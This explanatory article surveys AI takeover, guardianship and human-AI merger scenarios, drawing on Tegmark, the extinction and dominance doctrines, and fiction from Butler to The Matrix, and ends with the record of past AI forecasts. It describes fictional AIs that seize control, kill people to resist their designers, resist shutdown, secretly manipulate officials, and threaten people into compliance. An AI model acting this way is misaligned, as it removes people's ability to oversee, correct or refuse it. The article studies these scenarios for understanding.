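# AI takeover, AI guardianship and human-AI merger: the recurring scenarios and the evidence for them

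## The three scenarios and what they mean for human agency

AI takeover, AI guardianship and human-AI merger are three scenarios for life with artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than today's. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs without valid human consent, either suddenly or gradually. Under AI guardianship, an AI holds final authority over important decisions and uses it for human benefit. In a human-AI merger, people join their minds or bodies to AI through implants, uploading or close dependence on software. All three scenarios recur in novels and films, researchers' forecasts and arguments about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, describes a cluster of disputes over whether advanced AI would protect humanity, succeed it or cause it to lose its agency.

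Most versions of these scenarios involve superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) quotes the passage near the start of *Life 3.0*. Researchers now study how to meet Good's condition under the name alignment, which means the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue. This definition doesn't specify which people, so an aligned system could match only the wishes of the company that runs it. Merger scenarios also involve cyborgs, which are organisms with built-in technology that works as part of their body or mind, and uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer.

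### Who decides on a quarantine

Human agency is people's practical ability to set aims, to refuse or overrule decisions, and to change the arrangement later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines meaningful agency in nearly the same way, and sensibly adds that people can have it without supervising every action or understanding every component. The ability has to be practical because a legal right to overrule an AI is of little use to an official who has twenty minutes to decide and no source of information besides the AI. Any of these scenarios can be judged by how much of each ability people keep.

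Suppose a dangerous virus reaches a port city and someone has to decide whether to close it off. After a sudden takeover, AI systems make that decision for their own ends. They might quarantine the city because sick dockworkers would interrupt a supply of computer chips, or leave it open for a similar reason. Nobody can overrule them or take the power back. A gradual takeover looks much more ordinary, because the mayor still signs the order. But the city let its epidemiologists go years ago, and every mayor since has signed what the system recommended. A mayor who wanted to refuse would have no second opinion and no staff to carry out a different plan. This slow loss of influence, as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, is usually called gradual disempowerment.

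Under guardianship, the AI closes the city because it expects the closure to save lives, and it may well be right. Residents can complain, and a good guardian would listen, but the AI also rules on their complaints. Whether people could undo the arrangement depends on its terms. If the AI's authority lapsed unless a parliament renewed it each year, the parliament would have the final say, so this might not be guardianship in the full sense.

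Merger is harder to judge because the line between the official and the machine is no longer clear. A health minister with an implant, or with an assistant program that she has consulted on everything for twenty years, decides on the quarantine herself. But it is unclear where her aims came from, what happens when she disagrees with the software, and whether she can switch it off and still do her job. Removing an implant might take surgery. An uploaded citizen could not catch the virus, but would depend completely on whoever runs the computer.

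An AI can also refuse orders from people. Imagining the Digital Future, a centre at Elon University that collects views on AI, quotes a contributor who sees two critical uncertainties for 2040. The first is whether citizens can see AI's role in their lives and make choices about it. The second is whether an AI can recognise that an order would break the law or violate human rights, and refuse it. If a mayor wants to seal off a district for political reasons, an AI that refuses restricts the mayor's agency but protects the residents'.

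An AI that seized a country and then governed it kindly would count as both a takeover and a guardianship, because takeover refers to how an AI gained power and guardianship to how it uses that power. A handover, in which people deliberately transfer governing authority to an AI they believe is aligned, would lead to guardianship without a takeover, provided their consent was valid.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

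The fifth chapter of *Life 3.0* has a longer list of twelve futures, which Tegmark offers as options, not predictions. The chapter's last heading is "What Do You Want?", and he told IEEE Spectrum that he really doesn't like it when people ask what will happen. The descriptions in this table follow the one-line summaries in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, which Conn (2017) wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank Tegmark co-founded. The last column applies the three definitions.

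| Scenario | What happens | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Conquerors | AI takes control, judges humans a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them | Takeover |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate | Takeover |
| Benevolent Dictator | Everybody knows that an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Guardianship |
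| Protector God | A nearly all-knowing AI maximises happiness from hiding and leaves people a feeling of control | Guardianship |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only as far as it must to stop anyone creating another | Guardianship |
| Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace under property rights | Coexistence, with merged people |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace without property, on a guaranteed income | Coexistence, with merged people |
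| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy children and make a graceful exit | Border case |
| Enslaved God | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces, for good or bad | None of the three |
| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans the research that leads to superintelligence | None of the three |
| Reversion | People return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish | None of the three |
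| Self-destruction | Humanity drives itself extinct by other means first | None of the three |

Tegmark's list of aftermaths has no separate scenario for merger. He discusses cyborgs and uploads in the preceding chapter, but in the list they only inhabit scenarios defined by other features. Uploads exist only in the two utopias, while cyborgs also exist in the Gatekeeper scenario, so merged people can still live under a guardian.

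Descendants is awkward for a different reason. Conn compares the humans in it to parents who are proud of a child smarter than they are. SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* adds that the AIs kill nobody, but they forbid procreation and give people robotic babies to raise instead. A ban on children that nobody can overturn looks like a takeover. If people had freely agreed to it beforehand, it would look more like putting into practice successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity.

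The labels also make some futures look more different than they are. The three questions have nearly the same answers for the Benevolent Dictator and the Zookeeper. In both worlds the AI sets the aims, nobody can overrule it, and neither description offers people a way to take the power back. The large difference between them is in welfare, meaning how well people live and how they feel about it. SuperSummary counts both as peaceful coexistence, along with the Enslaved God, where humans hold the AI captive. Its other two groups are human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. This grouping is reasonable for readers who mainly want to know whether humans survive, but it shows very little about who decides.

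In the Protector God scenario, people feel in control but are not. In the port city, the health minister weighs the evidence, argues with her colleagues and orders a quarantine, never learning that the AI arranged the evidence to lead her to that decision. She would sincerely say that the decision was hers, and she cannot overrule a ruler whose existence she doubts. People in such a world would score high on a questionnaire about whether they feel in control, so telling it from real self-government would require cases where people tried to do something that the AI opposed, and succeeded.

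The Gatekeeper is nearly the opposite. People can close the port or leave it open, and there is only one decision they cannot make. That prohibition is final, and it is more restrictive than it first seems because, in Conn's summary, it holds back technological progress forever.

In the Libertarian Utopia, people might refuse an arrangement by walking away from it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses such "exit rights" at length: if people can leave, no one can trap them in someone else's utopia. The difficulty is enforcement. Something must be strong enough to override any community that locks its gates, and nobody can exit from that. So the three questions come back, now about the enforcer. (A quarantine is an especially bad case for exit rights, since its whole purpose is to stop people leaving.)

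According to the same post, positive visions describe where people end up but skip the dangerous period of getting there. Conn's summaries mostly have this gap too, which matters for sorting the scenarios because whether people consented depends on how the outcome came about. Most people under the Benevolent Dictator think its rule is a good thing, but the summary doesn't specify whether anyone agreed to it beforehand.

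### Three doctrines about the future of AI

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' statements rather than imagined end states, and arrives at a different set of three categories.

- The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. AI that does AI research would widen a small lead until no rival could catch up, and new weapons would turn the lead into military supremacy.
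- The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and that extinction or permanent disempowerment will probably follow.
- The replacement doctrine holds that AI will do much or most of the work that people do now, while states and economies survive in recognisable form and people go on taking part, if only as owners and consumers.

The extinction doctrine is the takeover scenario under a different name, and it covers both a sudden seizure and a slow ceding of control. The dominance doctrine has no counterpart among the three scenarios, because in it humans keep control of the AI and use it against other humans. It most resembles the Enslaved God. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the two doctrines largely agree about how powerful superintelligence would be but disagree about whether anyone will learn to control it in time. Human control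 might help most people less than one would hope, because whoever controlled such a system could ignore courts and elections. A resident of the port city, for example, could lose all say over the quarantine to a handful of officials with a perfectly obedient AI.

Guardianship and merger have no doctrine. Guardianship lacks one partly because of a step in the extinction argument, which holds that most goals a superintelligence might have would require energy and materials, so an AI outside human control would sooner or later divert these from human use. A guardian would have to be an exception. *Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, allows for one by including a world in which AIs treat people as benevolent gods would. It also matters that two of the four authors who sorted the doctrines work at ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns for limits on superintelligence. The four call the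 boundaries between the doctrines "sometimes porous".

Some views fit neither scheme. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares how different organisations picture AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe humanity out, fits the extinction doctrine. The Distributed AI Research Institute regards AI as something people can reshape or even reject, rather than as an existential threat or an engine of growth. On that view, the question of who sets the aims comes up before anyone has built the system.

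### Influence now and the chance of losing it for good

The answers to the three questions can change over time, and a society can be badly placed today yet safe in the long run, or the other way round. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two with a pair of quantities. They write $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ for the effective influence that people have at time $t$, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The other quantity, $Q_{\text{agency}}$, is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful agency, given that some specified hazardous process $F$ involving AI takes place:

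$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^{c} \mid F), \qquad P(E_{\text{agency}} \mid F) = 1 - Q_{\text{agency}}$$

Here $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of meaningful agency, and the superscript $c$ means that this loss does not happen. If $Q_{\text{agency}}$ were 0.9, the chance of permanent loss would be one in ten.

Two hypothetical port cities show the difference. The first gives an AI full emergency powers for six weeks, under a law that ends them on a fixed date, and keeps enough staff to run the city without the AI. During those weeks $H_{\text{agency}}$ is close to 0, but $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is high. The second city overrules its AI every day, but each year it dismisses more of the people who could manage without the system. Its $H_{\text{agency}}$ is still high while its $Q_{\text{agency}}$ falls, so someone who looked only at present influence would worry about the first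 city instead of the second.

Neither quantity is a working measure yet. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale for $H_{\text{agency}}$, and they leave open how influence is distributed among people, so it is unclear how to score a city where one official can overrule the AI but a million residents cannot. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ has no meaning until someone specifies the process and the time period. A low value of either quantity also doesn't show that people have lost their agency permanently, which would require a separate argument that they have no realistic way to regain it.

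The distinction does have a use in adding up risks. Let $E$ be any of three permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment) and $C$ a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to bring about. Then

$$P(E) = P(E \cap C) + P(E \cap C^{c})$$

The second term includes futures in which people gradually lose their influence while staying healthy and rich. Estimates that include only catastrophes set this term to zero, often without any argument for doing so.

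### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody can observe any of these futures, so all the evidence is indirect, and it is of several kinds. Stories show what people have imagined, and surveys measure opinion. A forecast records what somebody expected would happen by a certain date, and others can score it once that date arrives. Scenario exercises are usually not meant to be scored. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote five scenarios for advanced AI to show how different assumptions lead to different policy problems, not to predict a single outcome. Arguments are only as good as their premises, which can have little support. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, and notes that no empirical evidence supports them.

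Other evidence comes from existing systems. Tests and incidents show what particular AI systems did under particular conditions. Usage records show how many decisions people already delegate to AI. Clinical trials of brain implants and experiments with human-AI teams show what a close connection between people and machines does for certain patients and tasks.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the rest. Their pathway for gradual disempowerment has four steps: AI takes over consequential authority, people's agency erodes, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Records of AI use are evidence about the first step and perhaps the second. They can't establish that the loss is permanent, because even a loss of influence that has lasted thirty years could still end.

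## How fiction shaped the three scenarios

Writers had published versions of all three scenarios before anyone built an electronic computer. Stories about artificial helpers are much older. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces them back to the *Iliad*, in which the disabled god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens who can think and speak to help him at his forge. No one in the poem worries that the handmaidens might take over the forge. An English sheep farmer in New Zealand, writing as Cellarius, was one of the first people to publish that kind of worry.

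### Takeover, from Butler to The Matrix

In June 1863, The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by a farmer named Samuel Butler. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years before. Butler argued that machines evolve too, because usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. On this view, the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He concluded that people were building their own successors. His machines gain power without having any ambition or wants, because people depend on them and spend more and more of their lives tending them.

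One of the earliest takeover texts is also a guardianship text. Butler guessed that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better under "the beneficent rule of the machines" than they did in 1863. He expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. That reason holds only until machines can reproduce without help, so the guardianship may be temporary. Butler thought such reproduction very remote, though he noticed that people had every interest in bringing it about.

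He then changes tone and calls on people to destroy every machine immediately. If readers think this is impossible, he adds, that proves their servitude has already begun. It is hard to know how seriously he meant this, since the same letter jokes about a fertile union between two steam engines. But the test is a good one, because people who could not give up a machine have lost some control over their situation, even if the machine always obeys them.

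According to *Butler and Mesopotamia*, a later letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Butler described the 1863 article as the first part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The people of Erewhon have done what the article proposed. A professor's treatise persuades them that machines will overtake humanity, and after a civil war they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. They settle on that limit after a long argument over whether washerwomen may keep a certain kind of mangle. They keep the power to refuse machines but lose most of their technology.

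Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Its robots are workers made of synthetic flesh, and a single firm sells them worldwide to factories and armies. After a scientist at the firm makes some of them more like people, they come to resent serving, and their leader wants to be a master himself. The robots kill nearly everyone. While they surround the factory, the firm's business manager explains that demand really controlled production, not the directors. For years people could have stopped making robots, but nobody with the power to do so had a reason to. The revolt also harms the robots, who lose the recipe for making more of themselves.

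In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones that became a film in 1970, the takeover begins when the United States deliberately gives a defence computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off so that nobody can interfere with it in a crisis. Colossus finds its Soviet counterpart and joins forces with it to prevent war, the aim its designers gave it. When the designers try to regain control, it kills people until they obey. It then offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death. The plot involves no evil motive. Colossus is carrying out its instructions, and its designers did not include a way to revise them.

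The motives are cruder in *The Terminator* (1984). Skynet, another defence computer with control of the weapons, decides in a microsecond that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet's operators had tried to switch it off. Ordinary people have no say in any of this and can only decide how to fight back, which they do very well.

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have won a war against humanity. They draw energy from human bodies and keep people quiet with a simulation of ordinary life. In the first sequel, the program that designed the simulation explains that about 99 per cent of people accept it as long as they have a choice, even one they are barely conscious of making. This is very poor consent, similar to the feeling of control that people have under Tegmark's Protector God. In the first film, Cypher knows what the simulation is and asks to go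 back in. His choice looks more like real consent, but his request to forget making it weakens that impression.

### Machines that look after people

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is more about dependence on a machine than rule by one. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine delivers food, music and conversation by screen. The Machine has no aims of its own, and a human committee officially runs it, but nobody understands all of it any more. When the music goes wrong, people complain to the committee, then get used to the noise. One young man finds his own way to the surface, and the authorities threaten him with permanent expulsion. Eventually the Machine stops and nearly everyone dies. The story is closer to gradual disempowerment than to guardianship, because people still have their committees but can no longer manage without the system.

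Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) depicts AI guardianship. Its humanoid robots follow a Prime Directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They arrive as a commercial product, and their service is so good that competitors go bankrupt and customers sign over their property. The robots then apply the directive to every possible danger, including knives, cars and sports. They also count unhappiness as harm, so they treat unhappy people with drugs and brain surgery. Their inventor had made the directive impossible to alter because he didn't trust people with that power. He tries to destroy the robots' control centre but fails, and the robots operate on his brain to make him contented.

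The directive tells the robots to obey, but safety overrides any request that conflicts with it, and the robots decide what counts as safe. A rule that lets an AI overrule people for their own good needs someone other than the AI to decide what their good is. This problem recurs in many later arguments about guardianship.

Isaac Asimov was more optimistic. His robots obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human being or let one come to harm. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great Machines plan the world economy, and there has been no war or famine for years. The World Co-ordinator notices small errors in production and suspects sabotage by opponents of the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines made the errors themselves, to ease those opponents out of influential jobs. The Machines have extended the first law from individuals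 to humanity, and they judge that humanity needs them.

The story also explains why disobedience would not help. If a manager ignores a Machine's advice, his decision becomes data for the next calculation, and the Machine adjusts its advice to allow for his habit. He can refuse every instruction, and the economy will still end up where the Machine was steering it. The Co-ordinator finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, and Asimov gives her the last word.

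Asimov returned to the idea in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where two robots formulate a Zeroth Law that puts the good of humanity above the safety of any individual. One of them then allows a slow radioactive poisoning of the Earth, without consulting its inhabitants, because he believes it will push people to settle the galaxy. Applying the law requires a forecast covering thousands of years, so the robot can't be sure he is right, and the doubt destroys his mind.

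The most attractive guardians in fiction are probably the Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels (1987–2012), superintelligences that run the ships and artificial worlds of a rich society without money. Its citizens have more day-to-day freedom than most people have ever had. They vote on some large questions and can leave, as a faction does in *Consider Phlebas* (1987) when it opposes the Culture's decision to go to war. But in *Excession* (1996) a group of Minds secretly provokes a war that it considers justified, and citizens cannot vote on the plan because they don't know about it. Their influence on the largest decisions therefore depends on what the Minds choose to tell them. Because Banks simply made the Minds kind, the novels show that a decent life under guardians is imaginable but not how anyone would get such guardians.

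A fictional AI can announce a takeover and offer care in the same message. *I Did This Without Your Knowledge* (joec, 2026), a story on the forum LessWrong, opens with an AI telling a teenager called Seth that he and his family are safe, that it controls every device on the internet, and that it is now responsible for the planet. It can make anyone unconscious at once, and it admits that this is a threat. For the next month Seth must keep a charged phone within reach or stay near wifi. If he strays, he will feel a tingling and then something stronger. The AI also needs human workers, and it offers them high wages and promises not to punish anyone who declines.

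This is a takeover, even though the AI is polite, because nobody consented to it. Seth can refuse the job but not the phone. It is harder for him to tell whether the AI is also a guardian, because he has very little evidence. The AI tells him he can confirm its account on any news site, but he would have to read the site on a device the AI controls. It also promises to answer his questions honestly, but that would reassure him only if he already trusted it.

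### Bernal, the cyborg and the Borg

*Erewhon* also includes the idea of merger. A second writer in the novel replies to the professor that machines are extra limbs, and that human beings are "machinate" mammals who keep some of their limbs outside their bodies. On that view, machines are part of people and so cannot take over from them. The Erewhonians prefer the professor's theory and smash the machines.

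The physicist J. D. Bernal took the idea much further in his 1929 essay *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. He imagined people gradually replacing their limbs and organs until only the brain remained, in a cylinder, with its nerves connected to instruments in place of eyes and hands. The brains could then connect to one another and share memories and feelings, so that the death of one would matter less. The essay contains no AI, and power moves to the people who agree to the change. Bernal expected many to refuse, and suggested that the altered humans might keep them on Earth in a kind of human zoo, managed so skilfully that they would never notice. People who refused to merge could therefore end up under the guardianship of those who had merged.

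Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in 1960, in an article about space travel, for a person with built-in devices that regulate the body automatically. They thought adapting astronauts to space would be easier than taking the Earth's environment along. Their working example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that released chemicals at a steady rate. They argued that an astronaut who constantly has to check instruments to stay alive becomes a slave to the machine, whereas automatic regulation would leave him free to explore and think. So they meant the cyborg to increase human agency, with devices that regulated the astronaut's body but left him to decide where to go.

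The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, are a collective of cyborgs that seeks perfection by absorbing other species by force, using implants that suppress the victim's will. Rescuers can sometimes undo the change. In a 1997 *Star Trek: Voyager* story, Captain Janeway separates a woman called Seven of Nine from the collective. Seven demands to go back, but Janeway refuses because she believes the Borg have left Seven unable to judge. Janeway may well be right, but she is overruling a person's stated wish on the grounds that a machine put it there. If merging changes what people want, asking them afterwards whether they consent settles much less than it usually would.

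Sympathetic cyborgs keep their personalities but often don't own their bodies. In *RoboCop* (1987), a company rebuilds a murdered policeman and gives him a secret directive that stops him from acting against its senior executives. The heroine of the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) works for a government security agency and would have to give back her artificial body if she resigned. Both are in an uncomfortable position because a human employer has a legal claim on their hardware. This is a more ordinary problem than a hive mind, and perhaps a more likely one.

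### Cave and Dihal's hopes and fears

A handful of famous works can't show whether these patterns are typical. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. The last column of this table adds examples from the works above.

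| Hope | Matching fear | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: the loss of one's identity | Bernal's brains, the Borg |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | The Culture, "With Folded Hands" |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | "The Machine Stops" |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | *Colossus*, *R.U.R.* |

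According to Cave and Dihal, control connects the two sides of each pair, and this fits the stories well. The households in "With Folded Hands" wanted ease and got it, but they could no longer decide when to stop it. The last pair is especially useful for thinking about takeover because, in these stories, someone usually wants the machines as a source of power over other people before the machines rise up, as the American government did in *Colossus*.

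The four pairs fit the three scenarios unevenly. Merger corresponds mostly to the first pair and a sudden takeover to the last, while guardianship covers the two in the middle. A gradual takeover belongs under obsolescence, not with stories of robot armies. Cave and Dihal further argue that such perceptions can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI, even when those perceptions have little to do with what the technology can do. Their survey establishes that the perceptions exist and recur, but showing that they influence anyone would take a different kind of evidence.

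In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev look for that influence closer to politics. They compare three manifesto-like texts, one from each of three camps, on their visions of the future, their social values, their views of science and the agency they leave to people. The texts are *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute.

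All three camps present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes an international "off switch" for superintelligence, Andreessen proposes free markets, and the Distributed AI Research Institute proposes organised pressure from the communities that a technology harms. Each camp therefore gives the power to act to different people (governments, entrepreneurs, or communities with little power at present), so they disagree partly about who should set the aims. Andreessen also draws on fiction, associating his critics with old dystopian tropes such as Frankenstein and the Terminator.

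Three texts are a very small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. They find similar assumptions in official policies, from the European Union's AI Act to Chinese industrial planning, but say it is unclear how these assumptions reach policymakers. Officials might pick them up from lobbyists or the press, or might already hold them.

### WarGames and other cases of influence

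How fiction had its influence is fairly well documented in one case, the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983. In it, the American military has given a computer control of its nuclear missiles because some officers refused to launch in a drill. A teenager looking for video games dials into the computer by accident and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war, and the computer nearly launches the missiles.

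Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on the weekend of its release. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), the president described the plot a few days later to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers (NSDD-145), which gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting them. Congress thought this gave the agency too much power over civilian systems and reduced its role by law in 1987.

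The film did affect policy, but the policy concerned people breaking into computers, not an AI that controls missiles, which is the more memorable half of the plot. Specialists had been asking Reagan's question for years. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned about insecure networks in 1967. Through *WarGames*, his warning reached a president who might not have read his paper. The film would have been just as exciting if Ware had been wrong, and Vessey's inquiry was needed to confirm that he was right.

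Fiction has reached researchers and engineers as well. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way that *Erewhon* describes. Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, interviews the historian Jill Lepore, who finds science fiction and comic books among the early influences on Silicon Valley's leaders. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, referred to the film *Her* when he introduced a new version of ChatGPT. Finn thinks such people have misread their dystopias as something to aim for. (He also argues that stories in the training data shape how AI models behave, which is a question for experiments.)

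Engineers and the public seem to favour different fictional robots. Omar Mubin and colleagues searched engineering papers for well-known fictional robots and counted 60 utopian mentions, 40 neutral and 21 dystopian. The gentle rubbish-collecting robot of *WALL-E* had 20 mentions and the Terminator had 2. This is a reason to doubt that killer robots dominate the imagination of people who build robots, though it doesn't show that *WALL-E* changed anyone's design.

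### Why stories cannot show what is likely

None of this bears much on how probable any scenario is. Writers choose plots that hold an audience, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the resulting distortion a "good story bias". A takeover that succeeds in an afternoon leaves the heroes no time to fight back, so films show a war long enough for them to win. A slow loss of influence is even harder to dramatize because it doesn't happen at any single moment. Forster managed it by having his Machine break down. Fiction therefore greatly overrepresents robot wars and rarely shows office workers who gradually stop checking the software's recommendations.

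Storytelling also pushes writers to give AIs human motives. Čapek's robots resent their masters as human servants might, and Skynet behaves like a frightened general. Stephen Hawking argued that the real danger was competence rather than malice, since someone who builds a dam may flood an anthill without hating ants. The AI narrator of *Agent 002*, a takeover story published on LessWrong in 2025, similarly objects that the hero of *The Lion King*, supposedly a lion, thinks, speaks and acts like a human. The complaint is fair, but the AI itself sounds like a person telling an anecdote, and it is difficult to see how a readable story could avoid that.

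A story can test a rule against a case the rule's inventor had not considered. "With Folded Hands" shows that an instruction to keep people safe could conflict with nearly everything else they value. That result doesn't depend on Williamson's motives or on whether any detail of the story is true. But it establishes only that such an outcome is coherent. Estimating its probability would require evidence about how engineers write such instructions and how real systems follow them, which fiction does not provide.

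The repetition of these scenarios in fiction is weaker evidence than it seems, because writers read each other. Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) includes the Butlerian Jihad, a revolt against thinking machines. Asimov wrote his laws partly in reaction to stories in which robots turn on their makers, and Turing took his picture of a takeover from a novel. Three hundred works that borrow from one another count as far fewer than 300 independent opinions, and even independent opinions would mostly be about what readers enjoy.

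## Researchers' predictions and scenario exercises, and how they have fared

Turing's remark in 1951 that machines would take control "at some stage" has no date, so nobody can score it as a forecast. In 1950, however, he had predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have at most a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of conversation. Programs in 2000 fell far short of this. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute tests. Computers therefore gained the ability Turing predicted, but about 25 years later than he expected.

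### Dated predictions from Moravec to Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his timeline for AI on computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that the brain does about 10 trillion operations per second, and he expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. A Japanese supercomputer used to simulate the climate passed that figure in 2002 but showed no sign of intelligence. By 1999 he was predicting robots with the abilities of a lizard in 2010, a mouse in 2020, a monkey in 2030 and a human in 2040. Moravec thought of these robots as humanity's children and was content for them to displace humans eventually, which makes him an early successionist. He also argued that a person could survive having their brain gradually replaced by a machine.

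Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, told a NASA symposium in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He thought this intelligence might come from computers alone or from close links between computers and people, so his forecast covers merger as well as takeover.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that a machine takeover was almost inevitable. He reasoned that businesses automate to save money and that armies in an arms race give their weapons more autonomy. He also argued that among machines that modify themselves, those that drift towards a will to survive are harder to turn off. The publisher's blurb added that robots would have the brain power of cats within five years. The reviewer John Durant noted that Warwick wrote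 as if the chess computer Deep Blue had let Garry Kasparov win a match on purpose, and wondered how seriously to take this.

For about twenty years, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has expected AI to reach human level by 2029 and a "singularity" to come in 2045, a period of change so fast that people can keep up only by merging with AI. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet's rules give each judge two hours with each candidate, so the results from five-minute Turing tests in 2025 don't settle the bet.

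| Forecast | Claim | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computers hold their own in five minutes of conversation | About 2000 | No program came close; one managed it by 2025 |
| Turing, 1951 | Machines take control | No date | Nobody can score it |
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | 2010 | Hardware passed his figure in 2002, without humanlike intelligence |
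| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence exist | 2023 | Chatbots beat most people at many exams, but nobody had built a superhuman intelligence |
| Warwick's publisher, 1997 | Robots have the brain power of cats | 2002 | No robot had a cat's abilities |
| Warwick's publisher, 1997 | Robots are more intelligent than humans | 2007 to 2047 | Still open |
| Kurzweil | AI reaches human level | 2029 | Still open |
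| Moravec, 1999 | Robots have human intellectual abilities | 2040 | Still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Still open |

The forecast about hardware did well, but the forecasts about what machines would do with it were either too early or hard to score. Vinge's is hard to score because he predicted "means", and someone could argue that the means existed in 2023 but nobody had yet put them together. Most of the predicted dates are for when machines would gain an ability. Turing in 1951 and Warwick predicted a loss of control, but neither gave a date for it that has passed, so the record so far covers how quickly machines improve and includes almost nothing about who ends up in charge.

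How well predictions score also depends on who marks them. Kurzweil marked his own predictions for 2009 and found 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to mark the same year's predictions independently, and they judged fewer than half true or nearly true. For his 2019 predictions, the share fell to about a quarter.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI predictions

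Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had already examined a wider record in 2012, a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dated predictions put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, whether they were written in 1960 or 2010. That is near enough to matter but far enough away that few people will remember the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect human-level AI just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

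Experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Armstrong and Sotala explained this with general research on expertise, which finds that people become good judges when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. Someone predicting human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. (Surveys, which ask many experts the same question at the same time, have a separate record.) The study doesn't show that forecasts made in 2026 are wrong, because forecasters can now extrapolate from systems that already do much of the work in question. But it is a good reason to prefer forecasts that contain short-term steps, which scenario exercises try to provide.

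### AI 2027

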